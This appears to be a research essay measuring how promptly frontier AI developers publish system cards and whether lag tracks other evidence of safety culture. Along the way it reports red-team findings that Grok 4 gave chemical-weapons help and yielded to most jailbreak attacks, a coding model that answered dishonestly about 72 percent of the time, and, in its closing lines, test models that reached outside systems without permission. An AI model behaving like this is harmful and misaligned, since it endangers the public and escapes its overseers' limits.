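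One option is to use the threshold in California's SB 53, which, according to the National Law Review, requires a report for any "new or substantially modified" frontier model. But the developer again has to judge what is substantial. The simplest method is to count new model names and version numbers, and to list separately any unnamed updates that the developer described as important.

### Missing cards and misleading averages

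An average lag leaves out releases that have no card, so a developer can look better on this measure by never publishing a card than by publishing one late. Of OpenAI's two disputed releases of 2025, deep research and GPT-4.1, only deep research has a card, so the average lag is that card's 23 days. If OpenAI had published a GPT-4.1 card after 100 days, the average would have risen to 61.5 days.

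GPT-4.1 is better treated as a censored case. In October 2026, more than 530 days after its release, it still had no system card, and OpenAI had removed it from ChatGPT but not from the API.

Data on how long outside testers had access to models before launch have a similar gap. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, includes only cases in which somebody disclosed the length of access, and miclchen warns that these cases may not represent the industry. Developers are probably less likely to disclose the length when it is embarrassing.

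The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, handles censored cases without discarding them. It estimates S(t), the share of releases that still have no card t days after release:

S(t) = the product, over every day tᵢ up to t on which a card appeared, of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of cards that appeared tᵢ days after release, and nᵢ is the number of releases that had been out at least that long and still had no card.

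Suppose a developer has made five releases. Two had cards on the first day, and one got its card after 20 days. The other two came out 10 and 100 days ago and still have none. On day 0, two of the five releases get cards, so S falls to 3/5, or 60 percent. After day 10, the 10-day-old release leaves the calculation because we don't yet know what will happen to it. On day 20, one of the two remaining releases gets its card, so S falls to 60 × 1/2 = 30 percent, where it stays until day 100.

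An estimated 30 percent of this developer's releases still have no card after three months, and the estimated median lag is 20 days. The three published cards had an average lag of under 7 days.

The method assumes that recent releases will go the way older ones did. If the developer has quietly decided never to document its newest model, the curve will make its record look better than it is. GPT-4.1 has been out longer than any lag observed so far, so it stays in the denominator at every step and correctly keeps the curve from reaching zero. Grok 4's card appeared somewhere between 23 and 53 days after release, so anyone counting should draw the curve once with each figure.

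The on-time rate avoids censoring because everyone can see by the end of release day whether a card exists. But a card that is one day late lowers the rate as much as one that never appears, so the two measures are best reported together.

### How much a small count can show

Suppose another developer published 17 of 20 cards on time, a rate of 85 percent. Even if its habits never changed, the next 20 releases might give a different figure. A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. The textbook formula does badly with small numbers and here gives 69 to 101 percent, which is impossible at the top. The Wilson interval avoids that. For an observed rate p in n releases, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

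(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a developer with 17 of 20 cards on time (p = 0.85, n = 20), the interval runs from about 64 to 95 percent. For a rival with 12 of 20 on time, it runs from about 39 to 78 percent. The intervals overlap, so the difference of five late cards could still be partly chance.

The formula also treats releases as independent, which overstates how much evidence they provide. A company that decides not to document previews will be late with every preview, so ten late cards may reflect a single decision.

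### Releases since January 2025

Nobody appears to have published a dataset of documentation lags, and the closest efforts measure other things. GovAI measured delays between regions. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dashboard that tracks changes to safety policies and violations of them. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab counted the summaries of training data that EU law requires. It found 39 and thought 20 more were missing, based on its own list of who had to publish one.

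The table below therefore uses public dates, mostly from the developers' own pages. It covers a sample of leading models and omits some, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It includes deep research and GPT-4.1 because critics objected to them. Each lag runs from first public access, or from the announcement if initial access was restricted. "By" marks the latest date the card can first have appeared, and "n.e." means the date is not established. Where only the month of release is available, "at most" marks a lag counted from the first of that month, so the true lag is probably shorter.

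| Release | First access | Card | Lag or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| Deep research | Feb 2, 2025 | Feb 25, 2025 | Late, 23 days |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 14, 2025 | None | Missing |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | By Jul 2025 | Unknown |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | n.e. | Unknown |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | n.e. | Unknown |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | n.e. | Unknown |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 5, 2026 | Feb 2026 | At most 23 days |
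| GPT-5.4 | Mar 5, 2026 | n.e. | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | Apr 23, 2026 | At most 22 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | n.e. | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 3, 2026 | With the release | On time |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | By Jul 2025 | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | By Dec 5, 2025 | At most 34 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | By Feb 6, 2026 | At most 5 days |
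| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | n.e. | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | May 28, 2026 | At most 27 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | Jun 9, 2026 | At most 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | Jul 24, 2026 | At most 23 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 1, 2026 | n.e. | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 22, 2026 | By Oct 2, 2026 | At most 10 days |
| **Google DeepMind** | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Feb 2025 | None listed | Missing |
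| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 25, 2025 | Apr 16, 2025 | Late, 22 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | By Nov 18, 2025 | At most 17 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | By Feb 19, 2026 | At most 18 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Sep 30, 2026 | By Oct 13, 2026 | At most 13 days |
| **Meta** | | | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | By Jul 2025 | Unknown |
| Muse Spark | Apr 8, 2026 | By Jun 3, 2026 | At most 56 days |
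| Muse Spark 1.2 | Aug 2026 | n.e. | Unknown |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Sep 2026 | n.e. | Unknown |
| **xAI** | | | |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | None found by Jul 2025 | Missing at that date |
| Grok 4 | Jul 9, 2025 | Aug 2025 | Late, 23 to 53 days |
| Grok 4.1 | Late 2025 | By Dec 2025 | Unknown |
| Grok 4.20 | By Apr 7, 2026 | Apr 7, 2026 | Unknown, zero or more |
| Grok 4.5 | By Jul 14, 2026 | Jul 14, 2026 | Unknown, zero or more |
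| Grok 4.6 | Aug 12, 2026 | n.e. | Unknown |

Several of the 2025 entries rest on a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. In July 2025 the institute found cards for Claude Opus 4, o3 and Llama 4, but none for Grok 3. For GPT-6 Astra, the evidence is an analyst's note written the day after the launch, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), which refers to "the accompanying system card".

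Six of the 35 releases had a late card or none, and one had a card that was demonstrably on time. The other 28 have cards, but the dates in the table aren't precise enough to show how many days passed between the release and the card. Exact dates are harder to find than one would expect for documents meant to inform the public. OpenAI's list of cards has no dates, and Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) gives only the month of each release. Launch posts and archived pages would settle many of these cases. Until somebody collects them, the table supports only a best-case on-time rate, which assumes that all 28 cards were on time.

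| Developer | Releases | Late or missing | Best case, from first access | Best case, most lenient rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | 2 | 9 of 11 (82%) | 10 of 10 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 2 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| xAI | 6 | 2 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 6 |

The lenient rules raise the percentages considerably. Exempting GPT-4.1 raises OpenAI's best case from 82 to 90 percent overall, and from 67 to 80 percent for 2025 alone. Also starting the deep research clock when Plus subscribers got the tool, as OpenAI prefers, raises both figures to 100 percent. Google reaches 100 percent with one change, starting the clock at general availability, which makes the Gemini 2.5 Pro card early and removes Gemini 2.0 Pro from the count.

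xAI gains nothing from either rule. It didn't claim that Grok 4 was a preview or behind the frontier, and Grok 3 had no card several months after launch. The case against xAI's record in 2025 is therefore the least sensitive to how anyone counts.

Anthropic's record looks the best, but nine releases are too few to establish much of a lead. Even if all nine cards were on time, the Wilson interval would run from 70 to 100 percent, which overlaps the 52 to 95 percent interval for OpenAI's 9 of 11. Meta's perfect score is even weaker evidence because it covers only four releases, none of which has an exact card date.

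All six late or missing cards belong to models released between February and July 2025, when the table lists only nine releases. Each of the 26 releases since then has a card. Part of this apparent improvement is probably real, since even xAI now publishes cards. But many of the later rows come from Free Systems, which started from existing cards and so could not have included a model without one. A fair test would start from a list made without regard to documentation, such as OpenAI's release notes, and look for a card for every model on it.

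## What prompt cards contain and leave out

A card published on release day counts as on time even if it leaves out the results that readers most need. Finding out whether prompt developers also disclose more requires reading and scoring the documents, which several groups of researchers have now done.

### Two thin cards from April 2025

Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published 22 days after the model's release, was six pages long. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted a social media thread in which Kevin Bankston called this documentation "meager". He objected that Google gave no details of its red-teaming, such as attempts to get instructions for biological weapons out of the model.

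Bankston thought the gaps suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before the release and still hadn't, but he allowed that Google might instead have a new policy of withholding results until all its users had the model. The evidence doesn't establish that the testing was unfinished, because a company can complete its tests without publishing the results.

Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) reports similar complaints from Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group. Wildeford said that Google had published so little, so late, that nobody could verify whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Woodside pointed out that Google had last reported on dangerous capabilities in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. When the card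 came out, the newest public results of this kind were ten months old and described an earlier model, and publishing the same six pages on launch day would not have provided newer results.

Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". The fuller technical report followed in June. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* card, as updated after the model became generally available, refers readers to that report for an explanation of how architectural changes improved the model.

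Kahn and Nolan report that Meta's card for Llama 4, also released in April 2025, was about as long and detailed as Google's, and that safety experts criticised it too. They don't name the experts or quote a reply from Meta. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and no longer set out the kinds of harmful behaviour it wanted the model to avoid, which it had done for Llama 2. The card did include an estimate of the greenhouse gas emissions from training, 1,999 tons.

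Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, and the model's card was public by April 17, at most 12 days later. If Kahn and Nolan's comparison is right, Meta published its card sooner than Google did but included no more information than Google's.

### Scoring what companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities rate AI companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its 100 indicators, worth one point each, cover how a company built its model, the model itself, and how people use it. For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on one flagship model each. The average was 41. IBM got 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while Anthropic got 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

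The average score had been 58 in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the fall as an industry-wide trend. Much of the fall could come from changes in the Index. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators the same, made several of the others stricter, and added four companies that scored poorly. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74 percent. This could also have lowered the average, because companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers had to compile.

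Comparing what one company published on one subject at different times avoids these problems. In the 2023 GPT-4 card, OpenAI described how it enforced its usage rules through automated detection, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans. OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and had published its card by the next day, but Wan and colleagues found that card much sparser on enforcement. They quote only its remark that the model can refuse to use the image generator.

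Two of the 100 indicators cover whether the company tested its model before release and disclosed the results "concurrent with release", one for capabilities and one for risks. Twelve of the 13 companies met the capabilities indicator, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met the risks indicator. Most companies can evidently get some test results ready by launch day. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose capabilities more readily because good scores help to sell a model, whereas published risks could lead to lawsuits.

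The four companies that reported risk results at release also did better on the Index's four other risk indicators, such as whether the company names the outside parties it hired to test the model. Together they met 10 of a possible 16, or 63 percent, while the other nine companies met 7 of 36, or 19 percent. This is a rough test of whether companies that report promptly also publish more substantive reports.

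This is some evidence that companies that publish cards promptly disclose more, but it doesn't show that a prompt card is complete. A company earns the timing point only if it publishes risk results, so a card without them would earn nothing even if it came out on release day. The Index also covers only one model per company. OpenAI got its point for o3 even though it had released GPT-4.1 two days earlier without a card.

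Scores also depend heavily on who designs the test. *AI Transparency Atlas* gives both xAI and Meta about 80 percent. It uses three language models to read whatever public documents a search turns up and vote on whether each topic is detailed, only mentioned or absent. Safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45 percent of its score, while about a third of the Index concerns training data, computing power and other resources.

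Part of xAI's higher score may reflect real improvement, since the Index covered Grok 3, which had no card, and the Atlas includes the later Grok 4.1. That explanation doesn't apply to Meta, because both projects covered Llama 4. A content score therefore means little without the list of questions behind it, and two companies' scores are comparable only if they come from the same list.

### When almost every model has a card

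*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. It found cards for 498 of them, but only 376 models had fields specifically about safety.

With these numbers, the presence of a card hardly distinguishes one model from another. The 500 models form 124,750 possible pairs. One model has a card and the other lacks one in 996 of those pairs, or 0.8 percent. The two models differ on safety fields in 46,624 pairs, or 37 percent.

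Chae and colleagues also counted safety-related keywords. Their frequency depended mainly on the developer and hardly at all on how many people downloaded the model. Meta and Google, for example, used more of them than Alibaba's Qwen team. This suggests that documentation reflects a developer's habits more than user demand, which is encouraging for using content as a behavioral indicator. But keywords are a crude measure. A developer can mention biological weapons without having run any tests, and Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections offer only general disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content".

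Counting cards is still a useful way to compare developers of image and video generators, whereas nearly all the leading language models released since August 2025 have a card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 14 popular image and video generators. Several, including Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma, had no public card, and only OpenAI's cards for its Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. As the paper acknowledges, a missing card doesn't prove that a company lacked safeguards.

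### Why page counts mislead

Google had little room in six pages to report several kinds of dangerous-capability test and their methods. But length is a poor measure of evidence. Google keeps its full results in separate safety reports, so a short Google card may correspond to one chapter of a longer card from another company. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) notes that companies also use different sections, metrics and risk categories, which makes their cards hard to compare even when read in full.

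Longer documents can also add no information. Wan and colleagues found that companies' submissions to the Index had grown wordier over time, partly because the researchers had asked for self-contained answers. On 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same 15-word answer stating that the information was proprietary, which added about 400 words without disclosing anything. A half-page table with test results, the version tested and the test conditions would be more informative.

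### How to meet a deadline with little to show

If outsiders reward only punctuality, a company can improve its record without telling the public anything more. The best-documented way is to defer results to a later report. In its April 2025 card, Google deferred its dangerous-capability results to a report "coming soon". The card was late, so Google was not using the deferral to meet a deadline. But if Google had released the same card on March 25, the documentation lag would have been zero and the results would still have been missing.

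Another way is to test an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training or tuning ended, and publish those results with the finished model. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card came close to this with its benchmark scores, which Google openly took from the earlier "experimental" version. Using old safety results to meet a launch date would be more serious, because later training can change how a model behaves. Both that and a placeholder card filled in weeks after launch are possible, but neither is documented here.

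Bankston also worried that Google's policy of one full report per model family might mean no separate results for versions it fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, even though fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour markedly. Google DeepMind has since listed separate cards for many variants, including Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and image and audio versions of Gemini 3.1 Flash. This partly addresses his concern, although a separate card doesn't guarantee separate tests.

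### Pairing lag with a short checklist

The simplest remedy is to record the lag together with the number of required items that are public on release day. The list has to be short enough for an outsider to check. Six items would cover most of the complaints about the 2025 cards:

| Required item | What would count | Companies meeting the closest indicator in the 2025 Index |
|---|---|---|
| Risk results | Figures for each dangerous capability the developer says it tested | 4 of 13 |
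| Test conditions | Tools, number of attempts, safeguards on or off | 1 of 13, under a stricter rule that requires code and prompts |
| Outside testers | Names and dates of access | 5 of 13, for names only |
| Safeguards | Measured effect | 3 of 13 |
| Version tested | Whether it is the version released | No close match |
| Deferred material | What is missing and when it will appear | No close match |

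Each item i can also have its own lag, Lᵢ = cᵢ − r, where cᵢ is the day the item first became public and r is the release date. An item that hasn't appeared is a censored case, just like a missing card. A placeholder published at launch would then score "0 days, 0 of 6", and a thorough card published three weeks later would score "21 days, 6 of 6". Google's April card would fail on risk results and also on deferred material, because it gives only "coming soon" instead of a date.

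Checking a system card against a checklist takes more work than checking when it was published. Two researchers separately scored every indicator in the Index and disagreed on 138 of 1,300 judgements, or nearly 11 percent. At that rate, scoring six items for 35 releases would produce about 22 disagreements in 210 judgements. Language models can do the work cheaply (the Atlas team spent less than $3 on 50 models), but somebody still has to check whether the passage a model finds answers the question.

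Companies would also learn to write their cards to score well on the list. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as proof of good testing when it shows only good documentation. A developer could run an easy test badly and still receive a full score by reporting it completely.

A stricter list could also make the cards worse if it came with a hard deadline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that in-house teams and outside evaluators often work "under intense time pressure", which makes mistakes more likely. It argues that a common checklist would help because teams would know in advance what they had to report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with that standard, partly to learn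 which requirements developers would struggle to meet.

Some results are dangerous to publish, since a detailed account of how testers got weapons advice out of a model could help someone else do it. In such cases, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that the developer leave out the sensitive details, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Someone counting a card's omissions could accept such a statement in place of the missing details, but not the developer's own assurance that the results were too sensitive to share.

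## Whether late cards go with other evidence about safety culture

If a late card reflects a weak safety culture, developers with longer lags should also do worse on evidence that does not come from their cards. A company that puts launches ahead of safety probably does so in more than its publication schedule, so its models should give dangerous answers more easily and it should treat employees who object worse. Psychologists check a new test similarly, by comparing its results with those of other tests for the same trait.

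The comparison only works if the other evidence doesn't depend on the cards. A panel that grades companies by reading their cards will give low marks to a company without one, so agreement between lag and grades wouldn't be further evidence about safety culture. Even independent evidence can agree for reasons other than safety culture. A company with a large policy staff can publish cards on time, answer questionnaires and post its whistleblower rules without being more careful about what it releases.

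### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026). Seven outside reviewers, including Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Grades ranged from F (0) to A+ (4.3). Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well and could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

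| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall score** | **2.66** | **2.28** | **2.01** | **1.32** | **0.65** |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

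Of these five developers, xAI came last or tied for last in every domain, which fits the critics' interpretation of its system card record. Meta came fourth even though no Meta card is known to have been late, so its rank doesn't fit a link between late cards and weak safety culture.

The order in the middle of the table is less certain than it looks from scores given to two decimal places. OpenAI's and Google's scores differ by 0.27 points, which is less than the difference between a C and a C+. The Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on that gap. OpenAI's letter grade is also uncertain, since the Institute gives it a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

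The Institute has also long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes, and several panel members share its concerns. This probably lowers every company's grade more than it changes the ranking. But some indicators favor companies whose outlook is close to the Institute's, such as whether a company's leaders speak publicly about extreme risks and whether it answered the Institute's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered, while xAI, for the first time, did not.

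The Institute warns that by concentrating on practices it can document, it "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture", so its scores, like lag, are an indirect indicator of that culture. Even if lag and the Index agreed perfectly, both could miss the same hard-to-measure factors.

### How far the grades depend on cards

None of the Index's 37 indicators covers when a company published a card, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index gives points for results disclosed at release. A card published three weeks late but before June 3 gave the reviewers as much information as one published on time. The reviewers were also looking at newer models. Google's grade for risk assessment is based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the evidence for it doesn't include the delay in publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's card.

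The Institute does rely heavily on the content of cards for four of the six indicators in its risk assessment domain. For the indicator on dangerous capabilities, it states that its evidence "is drawn from model cards". Cards also supply much of the evidence on how hard companies tried to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, on controlled trials with human subjects, and on outside testing before release. The reviewers put Google slightly behind Anthropic and OpenAI because its cards were less detailed, and one reviewer complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment.

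xAI may have lost marks here through the choice of card. The Institute used the one for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, although xAI had published a card for Grok 4.20 on April 7, eight weeks before the cut-off. The other four developers all had their grades based on models released in 2026. Whether the newer card would have filled the holes is unclear, but a reader who takes xAI's D- as a judgement on its current testing should know that the card was two versions old by then, since the Institute's own benchmark tables use Grok 4.3.

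Without risk assessment, the letter grades for the other five domains average 2.60 for Anthropic, 2.06 for OpenAI, 1.88 for Google DeepMind, 1.00 for Meta and 0.40 for xAI. The order doesn't change, so circular evidence from the cards doesn't explain the ranking.

A looser kind of circularity remains, because most of the other evidence also consists of things companies chose to publish or tell the Institute. The Institute admits that this makes it "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy". A secretive company with excellent internal practices would get poor grades and would probably publish its cards late too. The two results would then agree because of the company's secrecy, regardless of how safely it works.

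### How little five developers can prove

The usual way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. For n developers, let d be the difference between a developer's place in one ranking and its place in the other. Then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A correlation of 1 means the rankings match exactly, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they show no tendency to match or reverse. The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if the rankings were unrelated. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

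Five developers can be ranked in 120 different orders. One matches a given ranking perfectly and one reverses it, so perfect agreement has a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If two neighbours trade places, each is off by one, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Five orders agree at least that well (the perfect one and the four with a single swap of neighbours), and another five disagree at least as strongly. The p-value is therefore 10/120, or 0.083, which is not significant. With five developers, only perfect agreement or perfect reversal is significant, so a gap as narrow as the one between OpenAI and Google could decide the result.

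The actual match is far from perfect. Counted from first access, the best-case on-time rates are 100 percent for Anthropic and Meta, 82 percent for OpenAI, 67 percent for xAI and 60 percent for Google. If Anthropic and Meta share first place, the correlation with the Index is 0.36. The p-value is 0.57, meaning that more than half of all possible arrangements would give a correlation at least that strong in either direction.

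Meta is the main reason the correlation isn't higher, and its perfect on-time rate was already weak evidence. Without Meta, the correlation rises to 0.8, but the p-value is 0.33. With only four developers left, no result could be statistically significant, since even a perfect match would have a p-value of 0.083.

So the comparison neither supports nor refutes the critics. If the true correlation were a moderate 0.5, a study would need roughly 30 developers to have a four in five chance of detecting it, and there aren't that many at the frontier. The Institute graded nine, and adding the other four to the comparison (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) would introduce differences unrelated to safety culture. The Institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things. Mistral, which lets customers download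 and adapt its models, told Axios that the Institute's approach penalises open models like its own.

With so few companies, the details of each one's conduct are worth more than the correlation.

### Tests of xAI's models

Evidence against xAI from outside its cards began to appear within days of Grok 4's release on July 9, 2025. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is a frequent topic, reported that the model answered requests for help with chemical weapons and other serious harms even when the user made little or no effort to trick it. SplxAI, the security firm that had examined GPT-4.1 that spring, tested Grok 4 more systematically. Without safety instructions, Grok 4 gave way to almost all of the firm's attacks, while GPT-4o resisted more often under the same conditions. Once the firm added safety instructions,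 Grok 4 blocked most of the attacks.

If xAI did test the model for dangerous capabilities, as Dan Hendrycks claimed, it either missed what an amateur found in a few days or knew about it and released the model anyway. Either would support the critics' reading of the missing card. However, the forum post is one person's work from launch week, and SplxAI sells protection against the weaknesses it reports. SplxAI's result also depends on the set-up, because a bare model supplied to programmers is supposed to have fewer safeguards than a finished chatbot, though GPT-4o did better in the same bare state.

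A month later xAI seemed to break a rule of its own. Its risk management policy of August 20, 2025 required models it released to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, with a dishonesty rate of about 72 percent. xAI explained that it didn't expect people to use a coding model as a general assistant. That is a reasonable enough argument about risk, but xAI still released a model well over a limit it had just published. The Institute's reviewers later found that xAI had no procedure connecting such limits to release decisions, which made the limits "effectively non-binding".

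The 72 percent figure comes from xAI's own card. If xAI had published no card, as when it launched Grok 4, outsiders would have had much more trouble showing that it had exceeded its limit. A developer that starts to publish gives its critics more evidence, so it may look less safe for a while even as its documentation improves. Any evidence that grows with disclosure therefore needs to be interpreted carefully.

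Later test results are more favorable to xAI. In May 2026, the Institute collected scores from outside benchmarks, which don't depend on what a company put in its cards.

| Evidence from outside the cards | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM Safety tests (1 is best) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 | n/a | 0.87 |
| Center for AI Safety tests (lower is better) | 34.8 | 42.3 | 57.7 | n/a | 47.1 |
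| Safety research publications, 2023 to May 2026 | 46 | 28 | 40 | 9 | 0 |
| Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

On the Stanford tests, which measure how models respond to harmful requests and whether they discriminate, Grok 4.3 tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If anything, the tie overstates Gemini's performance, because Gemini's average leaves out a recorded score of zero on the discrimination test. Including that zero would lower the average to 0.70. Grok 4.3 beat Gemini on the Center for AI Safety's collection of tests, where lower scores are better. Grok scored 43.9 and Gemini 99.5 on expert virology questions that a model should refuse, but Grok did much worse at resisting attacks on AI agents, with 90.1 against 68.0. Hendrycks is both a director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, which is a reason to give the Stanford result more weight.

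Google and xAI both do worse on these tests than the other two developers on the whole, as we would expect if late cards went with unsafe models. This is the strongest benchmark evidence for the critics' view. But only four developers have scores, and nothing links those scores to cards from a year earlier.

The reviewers still gave xAI an F for current harms and Google a C, largely because of how people had used the products. They cited reports that users had produced sexual images with Grok on a large scale, including images of minors. This is serious evidence about xAI's safeguards, and it does not depend on system cards. In grading Google, the reviewers also considered lawsuits over deaths and self-harm that plaintiffs link to chatbots.

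### Whistleblowing policies and staff accounts

Employees see what happens when safety and a launch date conflict, so their accounts can reveal more about safety culture than benchmark results can. The Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 points, including whether staff can report anonymously, whether they can go to a regulator, and whether the policy covers breaches of the company's safety framework. Of the five companies, Anthropic scored highest, with 5.7 out of 10, and xAI lowest, with 1.0.

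The other four are within a point of each other. Google scores 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4, and the whistleblowing ranking differs from the overall ranking only in that these two adjacent companies switch places. The correlation between the rankings is 0.9, but this is weak evidence, especially since the whistleblowing score is part of the overall score.

xAI's 1.0 also needs care. The Institute gave zero points wherever it had no information. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their policies, and Google and Meta described theirs in the 2026 survey. For xAI, the Institute had only its answers from the previous survey. Some of those zeros may stand for missing protections and others for unanswered questions. An employee of xAI who wanted to report a problem might not know either, which would be a failing in itself, but the score can't show that.

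A good policy doesn't guarantee that staff are treated well. Around May 2024, OpenAI faced a public dispute over clauses that barred departing staff from disparaging the company, under threat of losing their equity. Jan Leike, who co-led its team working on controlling very capable AI, resigned that month and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His account is the most direct evidence of the weak safety culture that critics want to infer from late cards. The two indicators agree in this case, since OpenAI launched deep research without a system card nine months later.

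For the other companies, the staff evidence has less to do with AI safety. The Institute criticises Meta for enforcing an agreement that bars a former director from disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach, but her case concerns a memoir she wrote about Facebook. A Google DeepMind engineer claims that the company dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his claim. These cases suggest how the companies handle dissent in general, but they are little evidence of whether anyone was afraid to report a dangerous test result.

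The Institute lists no retaliation case at xAI and only one leak, about a project that recorded employees' faces. On documented disputes alone, xAI would look better than Google or Meta, but it is younger and smaller, so it has fewer former employees to complain. The Institute says better evidence would be an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It lists no such result for any of the five companies.

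Safety research is easier to count. The Institute found 46 relevant publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta and none from xAI. It excluded model cards, so the count doesn't overlap with the evidence about late cards. The totals depend on a company's research budget and how often it publishes its work, as well as on its concern for safety. But company size alone can't easily explain xAI's zero, since Meta is far larger than Anthropic and published a fifth as much.

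### Compliance with the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, an August 2025 study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on all eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration, based on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the files anyone would need to run a copy of the model, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies scoring zero.

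OpenAI came first of the 16 companies, with 83 percent, in the same year as the disputes over deep research and GPT-4.1. If lag in publishing system cards were a good guide to how seriously a company takes its commitments, OpenAI should not have come first. Public reporting is only one of the eight commitments, so a company can do badly on it and still score well overall.

This is useful counter-evidence, but it shares a weakness with the Index. Wang and colleagues gave credit for what companies disclosed, and a company that protects its model weights well may prefer not to describe how. Their study also doesn't cover xAI, the developer for which the critics' case is strongest, because xAI never signed the commitments.

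### Prompt cards and the incidents of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published a system card for every release counted, and none is known to have been late. Critics had asked for this kind of record. That summer both companies also disclosed that models being tested had reached outside systems without permission.

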